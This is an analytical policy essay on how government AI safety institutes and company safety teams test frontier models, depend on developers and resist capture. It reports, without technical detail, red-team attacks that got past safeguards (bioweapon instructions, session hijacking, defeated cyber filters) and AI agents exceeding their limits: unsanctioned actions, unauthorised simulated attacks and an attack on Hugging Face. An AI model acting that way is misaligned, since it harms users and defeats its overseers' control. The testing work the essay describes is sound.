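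AI regulation has several of the features that worried Edelman. Developers helped shape the Code of Practice, signatories can expect more trust from the Commission, and Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Officials also cannot directly see whether a safety team's warnings affect its managers. They could easily accept a long framework and a well-staffed safety department as proof that a company is careful.

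The AI Office can protect itself by testing the product, which the judges Edelman studied could not do because they had no way to rerun ten years of promotions. An evaluator can run a model again and check whether a filter works. But this gives little protection until the Office has enough skilled testers and uses its right of access.

| Requirement | Sign of symbolic compliance | Sign of effective compliance |
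|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Its promises are so general that any release would satisfy them | It names tests and thresholds that a model could fail |
| Incident report | The company files the report and changes nothing | The company makes a repair by a set date, and that failure becomes rarer |
| Audit or outside evaluation | The auditor checks only that documents exist | The auditor repeats some tests and can publish a disagreement |
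| Responsible safety officer | The officer has a title but depends on the product side for money | The officer controls a budget and can take results to the board |

A weak safety team could still have good paperwork, so an inspector would also need to see examples of decisions. If a company has released 20 models and its required tests have never led to a delay, a new filter or a narrower launch, it should have to explain why. The reason may be innocent, such as engineers fixing problems early because they expect the test. Dated versions of the model and its test results could show whether they did.

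Inspectors could also question staff in some investigations. According to Mondaq, the AI Office may visit premises and interview people when it investigates AI products that a developer has built on its own model. This power does not cover investigations of the model alone. Where it applies, an inspector could ask the virus researcher when she delivered her result, who wanted to launch without it and what the company did next.

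## What do safety institutes and AI companies need from each other?

The European Commission can now order a developer to hand over a model, but UK AISI and CAISI have to ask for one. A company that agrees can limit what the testers see and can stop cooperating without breaking any law.

Companies often agree to work with governments because governments know things that companies don't. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse its models for nuclear purposes. The classifier now runs on real conversations, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. Much of what makes a nuclear question dangerous is secret, so Anthropic would have struggled to check the classifier alone. Safety institutes can offer similar help, since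 CAISI can test models in classified settings and UK AISI works with Britain's security agencies.

A government test also helps a company reassure customers and politicians, who have good reason to doubt the company's claims about its own product. The company may hope that cooperating will make stricter rules seem unnecessary, though this motive is hard to prove because companies gain nothing by admitting it.

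Hickson's reasoning implies that the developers have the stronger position. Only OpenAI can give UK AISI its next model to test, but OpenAI can choose among several testers. The system card for GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, lists hacking tests by Irregular, a private company, alongside those by the two institutes. The institutes are hardest to replace when a test needs secret knowledge.

### A voluntary agreement, step by step

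The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Under each memorandum of understanding, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company that broke one would risk bad publicity but not a lawsuit.

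CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI date from 5 May 2026 and also cover tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

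The most detailed public account of such testing concerns OpenAI and UK AISI in 2025. They began in May, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf, and three months before GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the British testers received:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not yet released
- versions of the models with some restrictions removed
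- OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that watch for misuse

OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. The testers tried to get around the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI's staff decided how to respond to each one. Some reports led to changes in the product, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules or trained its classifiers. The public read about this only in September, in a post by OpenAI.

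UK AISI could not delay either launch. It could warn OpenAI or tell ministers that a safeguard was weak, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model. The American government did hold up two companies' models in 2026, but through export controls and political pressure, not CAISI's testing agreements.

Even with generous access, UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, according to The Star. They can measure how often a model refuses a dangerous request, for example, but may be unable to tell whether the developer trained it on questions much like their test questions.

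The newest American terms are also the hardest to examine. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised the voluntary testing framework that Trump's June order called for, but it did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company that withholds a model is breaking a promise.

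### What the tests changed

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Combined with another weakness, they could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session, and CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early but found these flaws after the launch. UK AISI had been attacking prototypes since May, so at least some of its findings probably led to repairs before a launch.

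Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several early versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models. One attack the testers found led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, but does not give a date for each repair.

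These repairs made the products safer, but they are fairly weak evidence of influence. A company already wants to fix flaws in its own product, so nobody has to persuade its leaders. The restructuring is better evidence, because it must have taken engineers away from other work. Neither company mentions postponing a release.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and NIST both directed readers to them. All four organisations had a reason to present the work as a success. OpenAI reports, on AISI's behalf, the institute's opinion that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

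Anthropic included a section on biological testing with CAISI in a system card from February 2026. The GPT-5.5 system card has sections on CAISI's biology and hacking tests and on UK AISI's hacking tests. But Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI and none to CAISI in the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable.

A section about an institute's test doesn't necessarily credit the institute with finding a flaw. CAISI may have concentrated on measuring what the models could do while UK AISI attacked their safeguards. UK AISI found a method that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Credit is also hard to divide when the institutes work together, as NIST says they did on the 2025 tests.

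The cards matter to the institutes because a minister can cite them when defending an institute's budget. Developers write the cards, so they control part of the institutes' reputation.

### Access that another government can block

In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK pre-release testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute.

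Anthropic may not have had a free choice. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had also helped stop CAISI's publications. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

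An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". But UK AISI received Mythos in April and tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The policy may have been newer than the official suggested, or the Americans may have finished with those models first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, emphasised the Astra test when he wrote to the Commons Business and Trade Committee about Mythos 5.1.

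The White House changed its position in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan then announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1.

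The institute's good relationships with developers could not protect its access here, because that access also depends on the government of the developers' home country. The institute's minister could bargain with Washington, which its testers could not have done alone. Narayan did not claim to have settled the matter. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

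### What the institutes publish

An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. Some of this secrecy is necessary for security.

The two motives can be impossible to separate. In spring 2026, UK AISI's testers showed a New York Times reporter how they could get a chatbot to give instructions for making a biological weapon. For safety reasons, the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, which made the attack harder to copy but also spared the developer bad publicity.

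UK AISI publishes results that developers would rather not see, such as its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out more unauthorised attacks in simulations than the model before it. It also reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions during its own tests in July 2026. Staying silent would have been easier, because companies can use a tester's failure to keep agents within their limits as an excuse to withhold the next model.

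Administration officials halted CAISI's publications, so a guaranteed right of access to models would not have helped.

UK AISI has been less open towards Parliament than towards companies. The Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute in July 2026, and the institute took almost two months to confirm. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), a letter to de Zoete, that the date it then offered fell in a recess. The year before, OpenAI's engineers had met the institute about once a week. The comparison is a little unfair, because engineers can arrange a technical call more easily than directors can arrange evidence for MPs. But an institute that sees companies every week and legislators rarely may come to know the companies' worries much better than the legislators'.

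### Staff who used to work for developers

UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, almost exactly the cap on most federal technical salaries in the United States. Many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, according to The Star.

Some of the institutes' best-known researchers came from AI companies, among them Paul Christiano at CAISI and Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving at UK AISI. techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists Irving among the UK institute's notable early hires.

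Institute staff who used to work at an AI company know how it builds its safeguards and which questions its engineers would prefer to avoid. Companies may also trust them with sensitive information. But staff who test a former employer's model may be judging the work of friends, and may still own shares in the company. Future jobs create a similar conflict of interest. Some of UK AISI's staff call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave, and the employers who most want their skills are the companies they test.

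Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. After joining the government, he sold his stake to deal with the financial conflict. Anthropic's value rose from about $4bn at the start of 2023 to nearly $900bn by spring 2026, so a stake held throughout would have grown more than 200-fold before dilution by new investors. The sale cost him enough to be convincing, and he no longer profits when Anthropic does well.

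Selling shares does not change friendships or hopes of a future job. An institute could bar new staff from testing their former employer for a year, but it would lose their knowledge of that company when it was most up to date. It could also bar departing staff from joining a developer for a while, but they would then give up even more money to work in government. A safeguard with fewer drawbacks is to have a second tester, with no link to the company, review the results. A stricter approach is to refuse to hire anyone from a developer, and Collin Burns's removal from CAISI after four days suggests how much expertise an institute would lose that way.

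Institutes can also borrow expertise without hiring anyone. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, published a chemistry test it had made with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test contains 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, which answered most of the questions even after recognising that they might be dangerous. A centre of CAISI's size would struggle to write such a test alone. Scale has a commercial reason not to offend developers, but here it published a result that reflects badly on them.

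### Why companies want a bigger institute

By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to an Associated Press report in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. OpenAI has several reasons to lobby for the budget of a body that looks for faults in its products.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes that the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced AI systems and strengthen CAISI to do it. OpenAI also wants a single national system that builds on existing state laws. A capable federal tester would make that system easier to defend, and a company would rather follow one set of rules than several.

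More staff would also let CAISI examine more of OpenAI's competitors and finish its tests sooner, which matters to a company with a launch date. A voluntary testing centre is much less threatening to OpenAI than a regulator that can ban a product. OpenAI's request therefore serves its own interests, but members of both parties in Congress have asked for the same thing.

Companies support the British institute too. OpenAI and Microsoft have joined the coalition behind its Alignment Project, a research programme on keeping advanced AI under control, according to Security on Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Supporting outside research is less worrying than paying the institute to test their own models would be. But an institute that comes to rely on companies for a popular programme could also lose that support in a dispute with them.

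### Have companies captured the institutes?

An overseer is captured when it starts to serve those it oversees. Friendly relations and shared staff make capture more likely but do not prove it. The best evidence would be that an institute had softened a finding at a company's request without a security reason, dropped a test because a developer disliked it, or treated companies more gently when institute staff hoped to work for them. Advice to ministers that regularly matched what the companies wanted would also suggest capture.

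None of this has come to light at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and some of the evidence suggests the opposite. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes weaknesses in every system the institute tested, although of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. In November 2026, AISI's directors sent the Prime Minister a letter that cast doubt on current safety methods, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had wanted to please developers.

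But this evidence comes from what the institute decided to publish, and a softened report would look much like an honest one. To tell them apart, someone would have to compare the drafts that companies saw with the final versions, and read the results that the institute kept private. A few security-cleared members of a parliamentary committee could do both without revealing any attack methods.

A milder problem may also arise without any favours. UK AISI says its work on safeguards is meant to inform governments about risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Helping developers produces repairs that everyone can welcome, but if it took up most of the testers' time, they would have less left for questions whose answers might be unwelcome, such as whether a company should train a more powerful model at all. The directors' letter shows that they have not dropped such questions,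 but not how the institute divides its staff between the two purposes.

At CAISI, the danger seems to come more through the White House. If White House officials altered findings to suit the technology industry, as critics fear, companies would benefit without having to pressure testers. The halt to publication may have spared American developers some criticism, but there was also a security argument for it, and there is too little evidence to tell which explains the decision.

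### Money that companies do not control

Public funding protects the institutes from the most direct financial pressure. Private evaluators are more exposed, because the company they test often pays them or decides whether to invite them back. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal intermediary between evaluators and companies. It would accredit auditors, assign one to each audit, and collect fees from companies that chose to join.

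Who assigns an evaluator's work matters more than whether the evaluator is accredited. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2m a year and can replace it at will. The evaluator could then lose that income by writing a harsh report. If five developers each paid $2m into a common fund and a clearinghouse assigned the work, the evaluator could write the same report and keep its income, as long as the clearinghouse thought the work was good.

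Developers might still pressure the clearinghouse itself, since it would depend on their fees. The proposal partly addresses this with direct government oversight, but the fees are voluntary, so a company that disliked its auditor could leave and stop paying. Congress could prevent that by making the fee compulsory for every frontier developer. It would also have to require companies to give the assigned auditor access, or a developer could pay and still refuse to hand over the model.

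## How does the contest differ between governments and companies?

Safety institutes and company safety teams both depend on people who can overrule them, but those people work under different rules. *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, an extract from Wilson's 1989 book, compares a slow motor vehicle registry in Massachusetts with a nearby McDonald's. The restaurant had far more rules, including a 600-page manual that specified the thickness of a french fry, and it paid its staff less. The registry was slow because outsiders controlled most of what its manager might have wanted to change.

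Wilson listed three constraints that bind public managers much more tightly than private ones. They can't keep what their agency earns or saves, they can't hire and buy as they think best, and other people choose their goals. Most federal agencies have to return unspent money at the end of September, so they gain little by saving it. Congress decides how many people an agency can hire and what to pay them, while other bodies set the rules for hiring and firing them. If the registry's manager shortened the queues, drivers would switch from the Boston office, and the manager would have to ask legislators for more money to serve them.

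A company safety team operates more like a government agency than a business. It sells nothing, so it has no earnings to keep, and managers elsewhere in the company set its goals, staff numbers and compute. Its advantage over an agency is that the chief executive can lift all these constraints at once. OpenAI could move compute to alignment and monitoring in August 2026 without asking a legislature, whereas UK AISI's founders needed special arrangements for both hiring and pay.

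Terry Moe argued in his 1989 chapter *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* that many American agencies are weak because their opponents help to design them. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the chapter, quotes him as saying that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective". An agency's supporters expect to lose power one day, so they restrict it with detailed rules that will also bind a hostile successor. Opponents bargain for appeals, delays and other ways to obstruct it, and the president adds his own controls. At the federal workplace safety regulator, one of Moe's examples, labour unions introduced awkward procedures to force the agency to act, while business groups won an arrangement that divided its authority.

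This doesn't explain CAISI's original weakness. The Biden administration created the institute without a statute, so opponents had no bill to weaken and supporters had none to write protections into. A bill to establish CAISI in law would give opponents their first chance to shape it, for example by trading their votes for a narrower remit. Moe also thought that the first choices about an agency's structure usually last longest, which fits CAISI better. Its tests have been voluntary under both presidents, and it has never left NIST.

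People inside companies also help to design the bodies that may restrain them, as OpenAI's leaders do when they appoint the Safety Advisory Group.

Wilson and Moe relied mostly on cases, and surveys support only part of the contrast between public and private organisations. Rainey and Bozeman (2000) reviewed two decades of research in *Comparing Public and Private Organizations*. Almost all scholars believed that public agencies had vaguer goals, but in surveys public managers did not describe their goals as any vaguer than business managers described theirs. The two groups also gave similar answers about how many formal rules their organisations had. But public managers felt much more constrained in personnel and purchasing.

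Boyne (2002) found that only three of the supposed differences were supported by most studies. Public organisations were more bureaucratic, and their managers cared less about money and felt less committed to their employers. The finding on bureaucracy partly conflicts with Rainey and Bozeman's finding on formal rules. Opinion surveys may also miss real differences, because someone who has always worked in government may not notice how unusual its rules are. Still, the finding on personnel matches UK AISI's need for exemptions on recruitment and pay.

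### The main differences

The table compares the British and American institutes with safety teams at the leading developers. It leaves out the EU AI Office, which has legal powers that neither institute has.

| | Safety institutes | Company safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants money, and how fast they can withdraw it | Legislatures and finance ministries, usually a year at a time | Executives, who can change it at any time; OpenAI reviewed compute every quarter |
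| Who can dismiss the head | Ministers, or the Commerce Department and the White House | The chief executive or senior research managers |
| Rivals for jurisdiction | Intelligence agencies, other departments and proposed regulators | Research, product and security teams |
| Pay | Up to £145,000 for most UK AISI staff; a cap of $195,200 on most federal technical salaries | A median above $500,000 for software engineers at leading companies |
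| Freedom to publish | Depends on ministers or the White House | Depends on managers, though laws require some reports |
| Records open to outsiders | Budgets, hearings and some documents, but not classified work | Few, unless a law, a subpoena or an invited evaluator reaches them |
| What staff can threaten | To resign or, in some cases, to alert legislators | To join a competitor or warn the public |
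| What can survive a change of leader | A statute, foreign partners, shared testing software | A test in the release process, a published framework |

An annual budget protects a government unit from sudden cuts but makes it hard to expand after a surprise. CAISI could plan on its $10m for a full year, while OpenAI's alignment researchers might lose compute at the next quarterly review. A company team can also gain resources within weeks, as happened at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

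A government unit can gain new rivals without being consulted. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will try to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It gives companies another federal body to deal with, though its work need not conflict with CAISI's tests.

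Industry could create another rival to CAISI. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Demis Hassabis proposed an independent, industry-led body to oversee frontier AI after Anthropic's models returned to the market in July. He based the idea on the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body would need technical standards and evaluations, which are CAISI's main work.

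Company staff can sometimes make a stronger threat to resign than government staff can. OpenAI's employees helped to bring Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, though a safety team might not attract the same support. CAISI's specialists can also credibly threaten to leave, because they could earn much more elsewhere. But the threat works only if their superiors want them to stay, and the White House itself removed Burns.

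### Similar events in both settings

OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of the Preparedness team, and the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI. Both men headed their units and had little protection from their superiors. The consequences differed. Mądry got another research job at OpenAI, while Burns apparently lost his post because of a political dispute with a former employer. Chris Fall's resignation from CAISI may not be comparable to either case, because an official said his appointment was always meant to be interim, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

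Both kinds of unit also had to wait for resources that leaders had publicly supported. OpenAI's Superalignment team got far less compute than it had expected. The Trump administration requested $27m for CAISI, but in November 2026 the centre's allocation was still $10m a year. The government's figure was a dollar amount for a specific year, so outsiders could see that the money had not arrived, whereas OpenAI's own researchers did not know how to calculate their share. The two shortfalls cannot show whether governments or companies are less generous, because the White House had asked Congress for money and OpenAI had promised compute it already controlled.

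Members of Congress found out and objected when officials stopped CAISI from publishing assessments. When Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's estimate of the company's progress, METR could at least tell readers. METR is an outside evaluator, though, so the comparison is imperfect. A company silencing its own safety team would be a closer comparison, but outsiders might never hear about it. Government testing doesn't have to be secret. ABC News points to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

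It is harder to find a company equivalent for the renaming of a government institute. Britain's change from "safety" to "security" came with new partners and a narrower remit. The latest American change mainly affected vocabulary, since NIST still describes its "super intelligence" work as research, testing, guidelines and standards. Voters and foreign governments see an institute's name, so a politician can signal a new policy by changing the name and keeping the staff. A chief executive has less need to send such a signal and can dissolve the team, as OpenAI did with Superalignment.

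Frightening incidents drew attention to safety work in both governments and companies, but the safety specialists did not always gain from them. OpenAI's alignment and monitoring work got more compute after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House gave the most important cyber tests to the NSA instead of CAISI. This is probably partly because OpenAI could not hand the problem of controlling its own models to anyone outside the company, while the White House could turn to the NSA, which already had hackers and secret intelligence. UK AISI kept its testing role after the Mythos announcement because Britain's cyber agency concentrated on defence.

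Company safety staff also face competition between developers. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and complained of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. A safety team might persuade its chief executive to accept a delay in September, then have to win the same argument again in December because a rival has released a better model. A government can ask every developer under its authority to accept the same delay, so that none falls behind the others. Britain is less able to do this because most of the companies that matter are American.

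### Are government bodies slow but durable?

A government can work quickly when a prime minister cares about the subject and officials relax the rules on hiring. The British government turned a newly announced taskforce into an institute in seven months, and the institute later published its findings on Mythos within a week. This speed makes Britain's institute a clear exception to the common view of government bodies as slow but durable and company teams as fast but fragile.

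American agencies are also less durable than their reputation suggests. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62 per cent of the agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997. A change in political power was one of the main causes. Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives his count as 251 out of 426 agencies, or 59 per cent, which is still a majority.

An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, or about 6 per cent. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, explained that Kaufman had looked at the agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973, so he missed any that the government created and closed in between. This made agencies look more durable than they were.

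Lewis also found that agencies lasted significantly longer if Congress had insulated them from the president. Congress can do this by giving an agency's head a fixed term, requiring members from both parties or letting the agency bypass the White House's budget review. Lewis argued that insulated agencies tend to follow policies closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. Congress may also insulate the agencies it values most, which might have lasted longer anyway.

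This helps explain how CAISI could lose influence despite having support in Congress. The executive branch could replace its director and stop its reports without abolishing it, and a statute that only guaranteed its existence would not prevent either. Lewis also warned that a new majority can repeal an earlier one's laws. A fixed term for the director would more directly address what happened to Burns, provided the law also limited the grounds for dismissal.

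Statutes offer less protection in Britain, where a government with a large majority can change the law fairly easily. Ministers in parliamentary systems often close bodies their predecessors created, even successful ones. Lewis cites Moe and Michael Caldwell's argument that politicians in two-party parliamentary systems protect their policies by other means, such as spreading the benefits widely and organising the people who receive them. UK AISI has gained some of this protection by giving away testing software, working with other governments and helping companies repair their safeguards. A future prime minister could still close it, but would have to explain the decision to more people.

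### Are company teams fast but fragile?

Companies can act fast. In September 2026 OpenAI's staff stopped a training run within hours of an alert, a step no safety institute had the power to order. But some of OpenAI's teams have been short-lived. Superalignment lasted ten months and Mission Alignment less than two years, while the British and American institutes have existed for about three years.

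Part of this contrast depends on how one decides whether an institution has ended. Libgober (2020) asks whether an agency has ended if its former staff do the same work for a new legal body, and notes that there is more continuity under Kaufman's looser definition than under Lewis's formal one. OpenAI and the Financial Times similarly disagreed about whether the company's Preparedness team still existed. One could treat CAISI as one institution under three names because its staff kept testing models, but some former members of Superalignment also continued similar research on other teams.

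A fairer test is whether the same group still works together on the same problem. By that standard, CAISI has survived and Superalignment has not. Whether Preparedness has survived is unclear, because OpenAI has not described its working arrangements in detail. The institutes have therefore lasted better so far, but three years is short compared with the half-century Lewis studied.

Company safety procedures can outlast the teams that run them. OpenAI's testing for catastrophic dangers, which began under Mądry, continued under two later heads of Preparedness. Staff also applied the Preparedness Framework to Astra about a week after the company had divided the team's work by subject, so the procedure arguably outlasted the team too. The testing probably lasted because it was part of preparing a release, whereas OpenAI could disband Superalignment without delaying a product.

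A procedure can last and still become weaker. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been in place since 2023, but staff can no longer cite its general promise to pause. California's SB 53 bars large developers from dropping such documents altogether, though they can still rewrite them.
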